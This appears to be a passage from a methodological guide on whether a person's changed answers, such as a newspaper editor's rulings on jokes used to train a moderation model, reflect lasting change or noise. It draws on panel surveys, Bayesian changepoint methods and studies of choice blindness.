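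A third answer helps because flips and lasting changes produce different patterns. If the two possible answers are A and B, someone who holds A throughout but flips once is equally likely to answer BAA, ABA or AAB. Someone who moves from A to B for good will tend to answer ABB or AAB, and will answer ABA only if they also flip.

With a flip rate of 0.15 and fixed views split evenly between A and B, the probability of ABB is about 0.064. ABB can come from a B-holder who flips on the first occasion (0.15 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.108) or from an A-holder who flips on the other two (0.85 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.019), and we average the two because each kind of person makes up half the group. ABA and AAB have the same probability, since they also need one flip from one kind of person or two from the other. If ABB and AAB are more common than ABA, some people have probably made lasting changes.

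The table counts each pattern together with its mirror image. In the last column, 100 people change their view for good after the first answer and another 100 after the second.

| Pattern among 2,000 people | Nobody changes | 200 people change |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer three times (AAA, BBB) | 1,235 | 1,137 |
| First answer differs (ABB, BAA) | 255 | 304 |
| Middle answer differs (ABA, BAB) | 255 | 255 |
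| Last answer differs (AAB, BBA) | 255 | 304 |

The excess is the number of people who changed at that point multiplied by (1 − 2p)², where p is the flip rate. Here that gives 100 × 0.49 = 49, so flips hide about half of the changes. With only the first two answers, we would see that 28% of people had switched, but a flip rate of 17% would explain that equally well even if nobody had changed their mind.

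The comparison assumes people flip equally often on every occasion. If they flipped 20% of the time at first because they were still getting used to the question, the "first answer differs" row would rise to 325 without anyone changing their view. The last row would stay at 255, so an excess in the first-answer row alone is weaker evidence than an excess in both.

### What happens to changed answers in surveys

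Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey put the same questions to the same people three times over four years. They predict a person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight. If people have settled dispositions, the earlier answers are equally good evidence of the same baseline, so φ is 0.5. If people actively update, the second answer already includes whatever was still relevant in the first, so φ approaches 1.

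φ is easy to misread as the share of people who changed. In the example with 200 changers it would be about 0.58, but if the same people had changed and nobody had ever flipped, it would be close to 1. Kiley and Vaisey point out that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5. A few people making large lasting changes can also raise it while most people only waver.

Most of Kiley and Vaisey's estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 questions. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all 257 had been choosing between the two answers at random, about 129 should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference, about 18 people, as evidence of lasting change.

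That count looks too low by about half. The other 110 people went back to their first answer, and flips should produce about as many people who keep the new answer as who go back. So flips explain about 110 of the 147, leaving 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Even so, lasting change on this question was rare.

One exception was confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, where φ was 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first and second surveys, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency. The same wording referred to different people after the president changed, so this was largely a different question. Answers to the gay rights questions all showed some updating while party leaders were changing their positions. On a few other questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed any updating.

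This method makes little use of people who answer AAB, because it predicts only the third answer. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore fitted models to all three answers at once. The two main ones are:

- Settled dispositions: yₜ = αₜ + U + εₜ
- Active updating: yₜ = αₜ + ρyₜ₋₁ + U + εₜ

U is the person's fixed tendency to answer a particular way, αₜ is the general level in survey t, and εₜ is a temporary deviation. In the settled model, a deviation affects one answer and then disappears. In the updating model, a share ρ of each answer, including whatever was new in it, carries over into the next.

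They tested versions of these models on 536 three-wave data sets, treating each question in each panel separately, and compared them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A settled model scored better in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, while the rest showed no clear difference. An updating model scored better in all three panels for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars and have a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method because a gun normally stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should usually last.

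Vaisey and Kiley conclude that when someone changes a survey answer, we should assume the change is temporary. They also set out several limits. Their method can detect whether anyone has made a lasting change, but not how many people have. It treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to a move from "disagree" to "agree", and it can't distinguish a passing opinion from a guess or a recording error. The results cover only four years, so a view that looks settled could still change for good if circumstances changed.

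Longer studies find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, some lasting more than three decades. Lersch's model fits a separate straight line for each person, so one person's support for an idea can rise slowly while another's falls. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that this model fitted best on 297 of the measures and the settled model on 112.

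The dispute is mostly about how important change is. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some updating on most questions, and the changes Lersch found averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. Edelmann and colleagues then analysed 609 measures and found that changes within people accounted for a median of 9% of the systematic variation in each measure, with stable differences between people accounting for the rest. In a further analysis of British panel data, *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change* reports that allowing for systematic change did little to improve predictions of answers not used to fit the model.

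So adults do change their minds, but a single new answer is usually weak evidence of that. However, few of these people judged cases for a living, and an editor who rules on jokes every day has more occasions to rethink a standard than someone who thinks about a survey question every two years.

### Six dilemmas, three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, studied repeated moral judgments over weeks instead of years. Participants judged six dilemmas in which someone could save five people, but a sixth would die. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth. Participants judged each dilemma three times, 6–8 days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the cases harder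 to recognise. The analysis covers 288 people for the first two rounds and 241 for all three.

The correlation between first and second answers averaged 0.66. People reversed their judgment 14% of the time, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other. The rate ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient for their organs to 20% for the one about a visitor who could divert poisonous gas. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than a small step across the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, but few reversed more than two.

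Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected that if people were changing their minds for reasons, the changes would last, be more common among reflective people, and show up when participants were asked about changes of mind. The odds of reversing a judgment in the third round were about 4.9 times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who reversed, and two other measures of reflectiveness had weak effects in opposite directions. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these participants accounted for 18.8% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the changes did not come from reasons.

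The higher odds of reversing again are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In the 2,000-person example, even with 200 lasting changes, people who have already switched have about three times the odds of switching again, because most switches are still flips and people who flip usually go back. A better test is whether more than half of those who switched kept their new answer. If their views were fixed, half should have reversed again, but a rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that only about a third did. This estimate could be well off, because some of the others may have moved to the midpoint and the odds also adjust for differences between people and dilemmas. Still, a fair number of the reversals may have lasted.

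The self-reports are more persuasive. The 16% who said they had changed their mind made 19% of the reversals, so they reversed only slightly more often than everyone else. If many reversals did last, most people either had no reasons for them or didn't remember having any.

Another way to look for lasting change is to compare sessions separated by different lengths of time. If a person's views are fixed, two sessions a day apart should agree no more closely than two sessions ten days apart. In the kidney studies, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each session and found that agreement between a person's sessions fell slightly as the gap grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This suggests a little lasting change within two weeks.

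### How many new answers one editor needs

A newspaper can't simply apply the three-answer test to one editor. In a survey, one person's bad mood on the first day tends to cancel out another's good mood. But if a single editor rules on the same 200 comments in three sittings, a bad mood in the first will make many first answers differ from the later ones, just as a change of standard after that sitting would. So the newspaper needs several sittings on each side of the suspected change. It usually has plenty from before the change, because the editor's past rulings show the old view.

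Suppose the editor has always allowed jokes about politicians' looks, there is a 5% chance that this view has changed since the last ruling, and the flip rate is 0.15. The probability of an "unacceptable" ruling is then 0.85 if the view has changed and 0.15 if it hasn't, so each such ruling multiplies the odds of a change by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

The odds start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. One "unacceptable" ruling raises them to 0.30, a second to 1.7 and a third to 9.6. As probabilities (odds divided by one plus the odds), these are about 23%, 63% and 91%. An "acceptable" ruling divides the odds by 5.7, so two "unacceptable" rulings followed by an "acceptable" one bring the probability back to 23%.

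The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Chance of a change beforehand | Flip rate | After one new answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 23% | 63% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 95% | more than 99% |
| 5% | 30% | 11% | 22% | 40% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% | 24% | 65% |
| 20% | 15% | 59% | 89% | 98% |

Two new answers are nearly conclusive evidence of a change on an easy comment, but on a close call even three leave a change less likely than not. The newspaper therefore needs separate flip rates for easy comments and close calls. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, the rates for easy and close cases differed greatly. Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less consistent when they considered more of the patients' features, so an editor who weighs cruelty, political point and context may need more retests than one who follows a single rule.

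The prior, the probability of a change before the new answers came in, is harder to set. The abortion question above suggests a percent or two over two years for an ordinary opinion. The prior should be higher after an event that could change the editor's mind, such as the politician's resignation. Li and colleagues cite psychological research showing that preferences shift with experience, roles and life events, but this doesn't establish how likely one event is to change one editor's view, so a prior of 10–20% after a relevant event is only a guess. The developer should choose the prior without looking at the new rulings, or the same evidence will count twice.

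Each new answer must also come from a different sitting. Suppose that in 10% of sittings the editor is in such a bad temper that their view of these jokes is temporarily reversed, and that they also pick the wrong label by accident 5% of the time. If the prior probability of a lasting change is 5%, one "unacceptable" answer raises it to 26%. A second "unacceptable" raises it to 71% if it comes from a separate sitting, but only to 34% if it comes from the same one, because the same bad temper could explain both answers.

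### When nobody knows the moment of change

The calculation assumes that any change came before the first new answer, but the editor's view could change at any point and later change back. Lersch's straight lines don't handle this well because they suit a slow drift better than a sudden change. A straight line captures about three quarters of the variation caused by a single jump in the middle of a record, but only about a quarter if the jump came in the last tenth, where a newspaper most needs to find it.

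Change-point detection looks for such jumps. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that updates its estimate after every observation. It keeps a probability for each possible "run length", the time since the last change. For the editor, it would work like this:

1. For each run length, estimate how likely the newest ruling is, given the editor's rulings since that run began.
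2. Multiply the probability of each run length by that likelihood.
3. Move a share λ of every result to a run length of zero, because a change may have just happened, and let the rest grow by one.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

*Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) treats λ, the prior chance of a change at each step, as constant. A newspaper could instead raise λ for a few days after an event that might affect the editor's standard.

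In a simple version with only two possible views, λ = 5% and a flip rate of 15%, three new answers after a long run of old ones raise the probability that the editor now holds the new view to 27%, 70% and 92% in turn. These figures are slightly higher than before because the change could also have come after the first or second new answer. If the fourth ruling returns to "acceptable", the probability falls only to 56%, because that ruling may be a flip.

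The full method doesn't require us to specify the new view in advance. It can estimate the editor's rejection rate afresh after each possible change, so it can detect a move from rejecting 5% of these jokes to rejecting half of them. A choice between two fixed views wouldn't describe that change, because the editor has gone from a firm view to an uncertain one.

A simpler method compares a short-term average with a long-term one. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) uses the gap between them to detect changes in a user's preferences. Suppose a rejection counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The short-term average covers the editor's last four rulings, while the long-term average moves a tenth of the way towards each new ruling. After three rejections following a long run of approvals, the short-term average is 0.75 and the long-term one 0.27. After ten, they are 1.00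 and 0.65, so the gap shrinks as the long-term average catches up. The method is easy to run, but the developer still has to decide how large a gap counts as a change, and the cut-off should be higher for comments on which the editor often wavers.

### Lasting changes that nobody considered

The 91% chance that the editor's answers have changed for good includes lasting changes that the editor never considered. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any move to a new baseline, whatever the cause, and some of their clearest examples are habits, such as when someone starts going to a bar, makes friends there and keeps going. An editor could likewise start rejecting these jokes because a redesign put the reject button first, or because a colleague praised one strict ruling. Either habit could last for years and pass every test in this section.

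Repeated testing can also make a passing answer last. If the editor remembers ruling "unacceptable" last week, they may repeat it to be consistent. Suppose they repeat a remembered answer half the time and otherwise judge afresh. A second "unacceptable" then raises the probability of a real change from 23% to only 32%, not 63%. People sometimes defend answers they never gave, an effect called choice blindness, so confidently repeating an answer doesn't prove that it is a considered view.

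Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants became more consistent, with the correlation between answers rising from 0.66 to 0.74 between the second and third rounds. They may have worked out what they thought, or remembered more of what they had said. Kiley and Vaisey would count a view that formed because of a survey as real updating, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe a population. A newspaper should be more careful, because it may have helped to produce the new standard by asking about it so often.

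The opposite mistake is also possible, because a considered view may not last. Suppose the editor reads letters from people with facial disfigurements and starts rejecting the jokes. Two weeks later a satirist persuades the editor that public figures have to put up with mockery, and the editor allows them again. Both changes had reasons, but the rulings follow the pattern ABA, which looks like a flip. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge the same problem in surveys, where the answers of people who keep making real changes in opposite directions look like noise around a settled view. The newspaper could tell that both of the editor's changes were considered only if it had kept a note of the reasons for each.

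### The cost of waiting

While the newspaper waits for more answers, its model keeps applying the old standard. If the editor sees one such joke a week, three new answers take about three weeks to collect. A model that approves 20 of these jokes a day would approve about 400 in that time. If the standard has changed, the editor would now reject most of them.

AI personal assistants have the same problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of how well AI systems keep up with changes in their users, warns against dismissing a small but recent signal as noise, because it may be the start of a new preference. It also tested whether systems recognized that a short-term preference had expired. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with a text memory, still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

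How long to wait depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With a 5% prior and a 15% flip rate, one new answer is enough to pass the first section's 20% threshold, which applies if ignoring a lasting change would be four times as harmful as following a passing answer. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50% and two new answers are enough. If following a passing answer would be four times as harmful, the threshold is 80% and three are enough. If the newspaper wants to follow only considered changes, and not every lasting one, these counts may be too low, because the probability that a change will last is only an upper limit on the probability that it is considered.

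The newspaper can shorten the wait by taking similar jokes from its archive and putting one into each of the editor's next few sittings. Different jokes make it harder for the editor to repeat a remembered answer. The jokes should be about as close to the threshold as the original, because the editor would have called a much nastier one "unacceptable" under the old standard too.

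## Asking the person which answer stands

A retest can show that the editor's new ruling has lasted, but a habit that began when a redesign moved the reject button would produce the same result. To learn whether the editor stands by the ruling, and why, the newspaper has to ask the editor, who, unlike the ideal advisers in the philosophical theories, can answer.

### How to ask

The conversation takes a few minutes. It should happen when the editor is rested, and not in the sitting that produced the surprising ruling.

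1. Get a fresh ruling first. Put the comment back in the queue without its history, as in the blind repeat test.
2. Show the two conflicting rulings together, in random order and without dates, along with the headline each comment appeared under. An editor who knows which ruling is newer may favour it simply because it is newer.
3. Ask which ruling stands, and allow the answer that both do.
4. Ask for the reason.
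5. Put the comment, or one very like it, back in the queue about two weeks later, again without its history.

The screen for the second and third steps could read: "You have ruled both ways on this comment. Either ruling may be right, or both, or it may be too close to call. Please read it again and choose the answer that fits best." The editor would then see these options, with the first two in random order:

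- It is acceptable.
- It is unacceptable.
- Both rulings were right, because something about the two cases was different.
- It could go either way.
- I don't know yet.

A good follow-up question is "What decides it for you, and what would have to be different for you to rule the other way?" The second half helps because the developer learns little from a reason such as "it's cruel". If the editor says that a joke about a haircut would be fine but people can't help having a birthmark, the developer knows which other rulings ought to change. An editor who says both rulings were right should explain what differed between the two cases, so that the developer can give the model that fact.

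About half of these screens should show comments that the editor ruled on the same way both times, with the opening sentence changed to fit. Otherwise the editor will soon learn that the screen appears only when they have contradicted themselves.

### What people do with their own contradictions

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same choice in several formats. For example, a plan might appear once as two 50% chances in a row and once as a single 25% chance. A student who chose the safer plan in one format and the riskier plan in the other later saw both choices on one screen. They could say that the situations were different enough to justify different choices, or that the choices should match. Those who wanted them to match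 then picked the plan they preferred, though they could still change their mind and keep both original choices.

Among the 237 students who took part twice, 46.0% of these reviews ended with the student making the two choices agree. Students changed choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so an invitation to reconsider was not enough to make people change their answers. Students may still have felt some pressure when the screen pointed out a contradiction. The comparison screens can't rule this out, because they had no contradiction to point out.

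People's reasons matter as much as the number of revisions, because a developer who only counted revisions would mix up slips, new views and close calls. When students revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that the first one had been a mistake, 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, and 9.4% of the time that they liked some of the options equally. When they kept conflicting choices, they mostly said that the situations were different (56.8%) or that they liked some options equally (24.9%).

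The revisions mostly made the students' choices more consistent. Students showed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% by the end of the second session. They also moved slightly towards riskier plans. In Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model, this shift comes from fewer errors, with no clear change in the students' average taste for risk. Students did not get better at following the principle that an option someone has already turned down should not affect their next choice. They broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end, so some of them probably broke it on purpose.

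Reconsidered answers were only a little more stable than first answers. Some students saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, which were two to four weeks apart. Their first answers matched across sessions 72.5% of the time, and their final answers matched 77.7% of the time. If we treat every choice as having two options, these figures imply that the flip rate fell from about 16% to about 13%. A ruling the editor has endorsed once therefore still needs the later retest.

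Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered 110 participants, mostly students, six rules that could make choices for them, with real money at stake. Under one rule, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. About 85% of participants wanted each rule, and only about 10% wanted its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to catch people who would agree to anything. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

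Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had wanted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they did nothing.

The rule closest to the editor's situation is that someone who chooses A over B once should always do so. Participants changed their choices to follow it in 79% of 52 conflicts, and nobody dropped the rule to keep their choices. So when people answer the same question in two ways, they usually agree that one answer was wrong. But these participants gave both answers within a session of about an hour, which left little time for a considered change. An editor whose rulings are months apart has more reason to say that both were right at the time.

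Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found more resistance in 1974. They studied the sure-thing principle, which says that your choice should not depend on any part of the outcome that is the same for every option. Few people who had broken the principle changed their choices after hearing the argument for it. In a second experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, people read arguments on both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, though most of them followed the principle in one of the two problems.

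Slovic and Tversky's first study had only 29 participants making hypothetical choices, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, cite later work with real payments that supports it. They also changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design by leaving out the absurd opposite rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and by choosing lotteries that gave people a reason to break a rule. In one problem, the first lottery has better odds than the second. It has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for the second, and both have a 20% chance of paying €30. But one draw settles both lotteries, and in a fifth of draws the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to see that happen might choose the second on purpose.

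Among the violations that could be clearly classified from people's answers, about 70% were intentional. In these cases, the person kept breaking the rule and in the end did not want the rule. So whether people revise their answers depends partly on whether they had a good reason to treat the cases differently. If the newspaper's screen offered only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the editor could not defend a deliberate exception.

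### When the person's goal has changed

A person's goals have more time to change when their choices are months apart. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied researchers using an AI assistant that writes reports on the scientific literature. For each query, the assistant proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researcher ticked the ones they wanted and gave reasons. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old queries.

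The participants' new selections predicted their old ones with an F1 score of 0.672. This score gives equal weight to selected and rejected actions and runs from about 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. GPT-5, which had seen each person's past selections, scored 0.664 on the same cases.

The written reasons show that some of the changes were not noise. One researcher asked for a new way of interpreting language models' false statements, but later rejected it because they now wanted solutions. Another wanted a report on fall detection to start with definitions for its audience, but dropped them after imagining reading the report themselves, because they "already know what a fall is". Neither researcher's first answer was necessarily a mistake. If a model treated the second case as a change of taste, it would leave out definitions the next time the researcher was writing for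 an audience. Balepur and colleagues give examples but no count, so we can't tell how many of the changes came from new goals.

Although the two scores are close, two researchers predicted their own earlier selections much better than GPT-5 did, scoring 0.945 and 0.823. GPT-5 did better than the least consistent researchers, the lowest of whom scored 0.434. Each person's score rests on only about 32 actions, so the individual figures are rough, but they suggest that some people need asking much more often than others.

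### Defending choices they never made

The main objection to asking is that people will explain choices they never made. In the original choice blindness experiments, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing faces they had rejected. In later studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the secret changes to their answers, but some defended the reverse of their own position on contested issues.

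Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, summarises those studies and reports a new one on the kind of judgment used to train AI systems. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. Four times per person, the page asking for their reasons presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. When people missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write.

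People may also adopt the swapped choice. Wu cites one study in which swapping people's preferences between faces affected their later choices, and another in which secretly reversing their political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. If a software error shows the editor a ruling they never made, they might explain it, believe it and keep applying it. For the same reason, the newspaper should not use fake rulings to test the editor's attention.

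The editor is in a better position than Wu's participants, who saw only the swapped answer when they explained their choice. The editor would see the comment and both rulings, and both rulings would really be theirs. Many of the AI answers were probably also hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. So the editor is unlikely to be wrong about which rulings they gave.

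The editor could easily be wrong about the reasons for a ruling. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. The editor may likewise be unaware that the order of the buttons affected a ruling. If the editor could explain either ruling equally well, explaining one doesn't show that it is the considered one. The moral-dilemma study gives another reason for caution, because people who said they had changed their minds reversed their judgments only slightly more often than everyone else.

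Explanations can still reflect something of the original judgment. When Wu's participants failed to report a swap, they sometimes gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen and not the one in front of them. This is another reason to keep the notes the editor writes when making a ruling.

### Pressure to look consistent

An editor who sees two conflicting rulings side by side may pick one just to avoid looking careless. *Fallible but improvable*, the abstract of a 2026 conference paper, reports a relevant experiment in which 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases twice. In the second round, one group saw the cases separately and another saw each pair together. A third group also saw the pairs together, but only after looking at their own first answers and saying whether they were consistent.

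A measure of the gap between people's answers to paired cases fell by 23% in the first group, 38% in the second and 48% in the third. Seeing the pairs together clearly helped. The further drop in the third group could have been due to chance (p = 0.069), and people fully resolved about the same share of their inconsistencies with the explicit prompt (51%) as without it (52%). This is at most weak evidence that pointing out a contradiction puts pressure on people. Even a clear effect might not have been due to pressure, because the prompt also gave people another chance to think.

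In an online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck offered 500 people a sensible rule and its opposite, then let them resolve any conflicts between the rules and their choices. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with the sensible rule and 31% of conflicts with its opposite. If people revise their choices to fit a bad rule as readily as a good one, a revision is poor evidence that the first choice was a mistake.

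Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who understood the task less well were more likely to want the bad rule, and they suspect that online participants paid less attention. In the laboratory, across all the rules, people changed their choices to fit a sensible rule 47% of the time and to fit an opposite one only 20% of the time. An experienced editor who knows what the rules are for should behave more like the laboratory group, but may not after working through a long queue.

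Neutral wording removes some of the pressure, especially if "both were right" and "it could go either way" are offered as ordinary answers. The retest two weeks later helps more, because the editor rules without seeing a contradiction and so has less reason to resolve one. An editor who remembers the conversation may still repeat what they said, so stronger evidence requires testing whether the editor's stated reason predicts their rulings on comments nobody has discussed with them.

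### Testing a reason on new comments

Suppose the joke mocked a politician's birthmark. Asked about the two rulings, the editor chooses "unacceptable" and writes: "Nobody can help a birthmark. A bad haircut is fair game." The developer finds eight new jokes about politicians in the archive, all about as harsh as the original. Four are about birthmarks, scars or a limp, and four are about hair or clothes. Before the editor sees them, the developer writes down what each explanation predicts:

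| Explanation | Birthmarks, scars, a limp | Hair and clothes |
|---|---|---|
| The editor now follows the stated reason | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| The old standard still holds | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The editor is in a bad mood, or now rejects every joke about looks | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The jokes go into the ordinary queue over several sittings. The editor rejects all four in the first group and one in the second.

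As with the retests, a flip rate of 15% means that each ruling on which two explanations differ multiplies the odds by about 5.7 in favour of the one that matches the ruling. The stated reason and the old standard differ on the first four jokes, and the stated reason matches all four rulings. This multiplies its odds relative to the old standard by about 1,030 (the unrounded factor to the fourth power). The stated reason and the third explanation differ on the other four jokes. The stated reason matches three of those rulings and misses one, which multiplies its odds relative to the third explanation by about 32.

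Suppose that after the conversation the developer had put the chances of the three explanations at 30%, 50% and 20%. They would now be about 98% for the stated reason, 2% for the mood or wider ban, and well under 1% for the old standard. If the editor had instead rejected two jokes from each group, the evidence would have cancelled out and left the chances unchanged. In that case the developer should not teach the reason to the model, even if it sounded convincing.

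A colleague who hasn't seen the new rulings should make the predictions from the editor's note alone. This stops the developer from stretching the reason to fit the results. It also tests the note, because if two colleagues make different predictions from it, the reason is too vague and the editor needs to say more.

The test can't distinguish a reason that produced the ruling from one the editor made up when asked and then adopted. This matters less than it may seem for a model that predicts what the editor stands by, as long as the editor keeps applying the reason and still endorses it.

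Balepur and colleagues' results give little support for skipping the test and giving the model the editor's reasons instead. When GPT-5 could already see a researcher's past selections, adding their written reasons barely changed its score (0.684, up from 0.683). When it worked from five general rules that each researcher had written about their ideal system, it scored only 0.603. When the assistant proposed new actions, researchers picked 85.7% of those based on their past selections and 74.1% of those based on their stated rules. These averages cover every selection, and most selections involve no change of mind, so a reason could still be very useful in the few cases where someone has changed. Even then, it is safest to use the reason to decide which comments to show the editor next, and to train the model on the editor's rulings.

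### When a question is worth its cost

Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the model does. Suppose that following a passing answer and ignoring a lasting change are equally harmful, and that either mistake would leave 100 comments wrongly handled before somebody noticed. Suppose also that the editor's answer to the question is right 85% of the time, whether or not the standard has changed. The expected number of wrongly handled comments is then:

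| Chance that the standard has changed | Without asking | With asking | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 23% | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 91% | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If the model doesn't ask, it does whatever is more likely to be right. When the chance of a change is 5%, it ignores the new ruling, and it should still ignore it if the editor says that the standard has changed, because that answer raises the chance to only 23%. When the chance is 91%, it follows the new ruling, and it should still follow it if the editor says that the standard hasn't changed. Under these assumptions, asking can help only when the chance of a change is between 15% and 85%. That range would be wider if the editor's answers were more reliable, and it would shift if one mistake were worse than the other.

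In 2017, moderators at the New York Times each handled about 860 comments a day. At that pace, assuming an eight-hour day, an editor could handle three or four comments in the time a two-minute question takes. The question is worth asking if it prevents eight mistakes, but not if the joke is so rare that a wrong decision would affect only ten comments and asking would prevent less than one mistake on average. The new-case test takes less extra time than it appears to, because the editor rules on those comments as part of the normal queue.

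Too many questions may also make the answers worse. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of their first conflicts unresolved and 40% of their last ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was much clearer in another version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves. They accepted more rules, faced more conflicts as a result, and left 33% of their first conflicts and 65% of their last ones unresolved. The newspaper should therefore ask about the most common kinds of comment first and keep to a few questions in each sitting. Close calls should usually come last, since those comments could often go either way.

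When a person's goals change often, it is better to ask what they want this time than which old answer stands. Balepur and colleagues recommend something similar for their less predictable researchers, who could keep selecting the actions they want for each report. If the editor starts choosing comments for the schools edition, asking first about the edition's purpose could replace dozens of questions about individual jokes.

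## When judging examples changes the person's own standard

People often work out what they mean by a category while they apply it. For example, an editor may not notice until labeling comments that they object to remarks about birthmarks but not to remarks about haircuts. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. It gives people a good reason to contradict their earlier answers, and a developer who treats those contradictions as noise may train the model on a standard the editor no longer holds.

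### How it happens in one long batch

Suppose the newspaper asks the editor to label 400 archived comments about politicians' looks. The editor starts with the simple rule that politicians have to put up with such jokes.

Comment 12 mocks a minister's haircut, and the editor allows it. Comment 31 mocks a minister's limp. The editor feels uneasy but allows it too, because the rule makes no exception. Comment 90 is about a burn scar, and the editor allows it mainly to be consistent with the ruling on the limp.

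Then comment 140, a joke about a birthmark, arrives just after one about a fake tan, and side by side they seem quite different. The editor rejects the birthmark joke and starts to distinguish between features people choose and features they can't help. Comment 260 mocks a wig worn after chemotherapy, which fits neither group well, so the editor extends the rule to anything people do because of an illness.

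The rulings on the limp and the scar contradict the editor's final standard. The editor read both comments properly and applied the only rule available at the time, so the rulings weren't careless mistakes, but they would count as flips in a blind repeat test.

### How often experts shift

Kulesza and colleagues had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that the experts gave the same label both times for 81.7% of the pages on average. If there were only two possible labels and every change was noise, that would imply a flip rate of about 10% in each round.

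But for six of the nine experts, the changes went in one direction more often than chance would plausibly explain. When someone wavers around a fixed standard, about as many pages should move into the category as out of it. With two labels and 37 changed pages, the split has to reach about 25 to 12 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If nobody's standard had shifted, we would expect fewer than one expert in nine to show such an imbalance.

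This test can give a false positive or a false negative. An expert who was in a generous mood in one session would also move more pages one way than the other. An expert who began to include one kind of page and exclude another could move equal numbers each way, so the test would miss a real refinement.

### Grouping first and deciding later

In ordinary labeling software, people mark each item yes or no as it appears. Structured labeling, an alternative from Kulesza and colleagues, lets people sort items into named groups within each category. Someone labeling pictures of cats could put lions in a separate group and decide whether they count as cats after seeing more of them. The person could later move the whole group to the other category, merge it with another group or split it. A second version of the tool also recommended groups and showed similar items.

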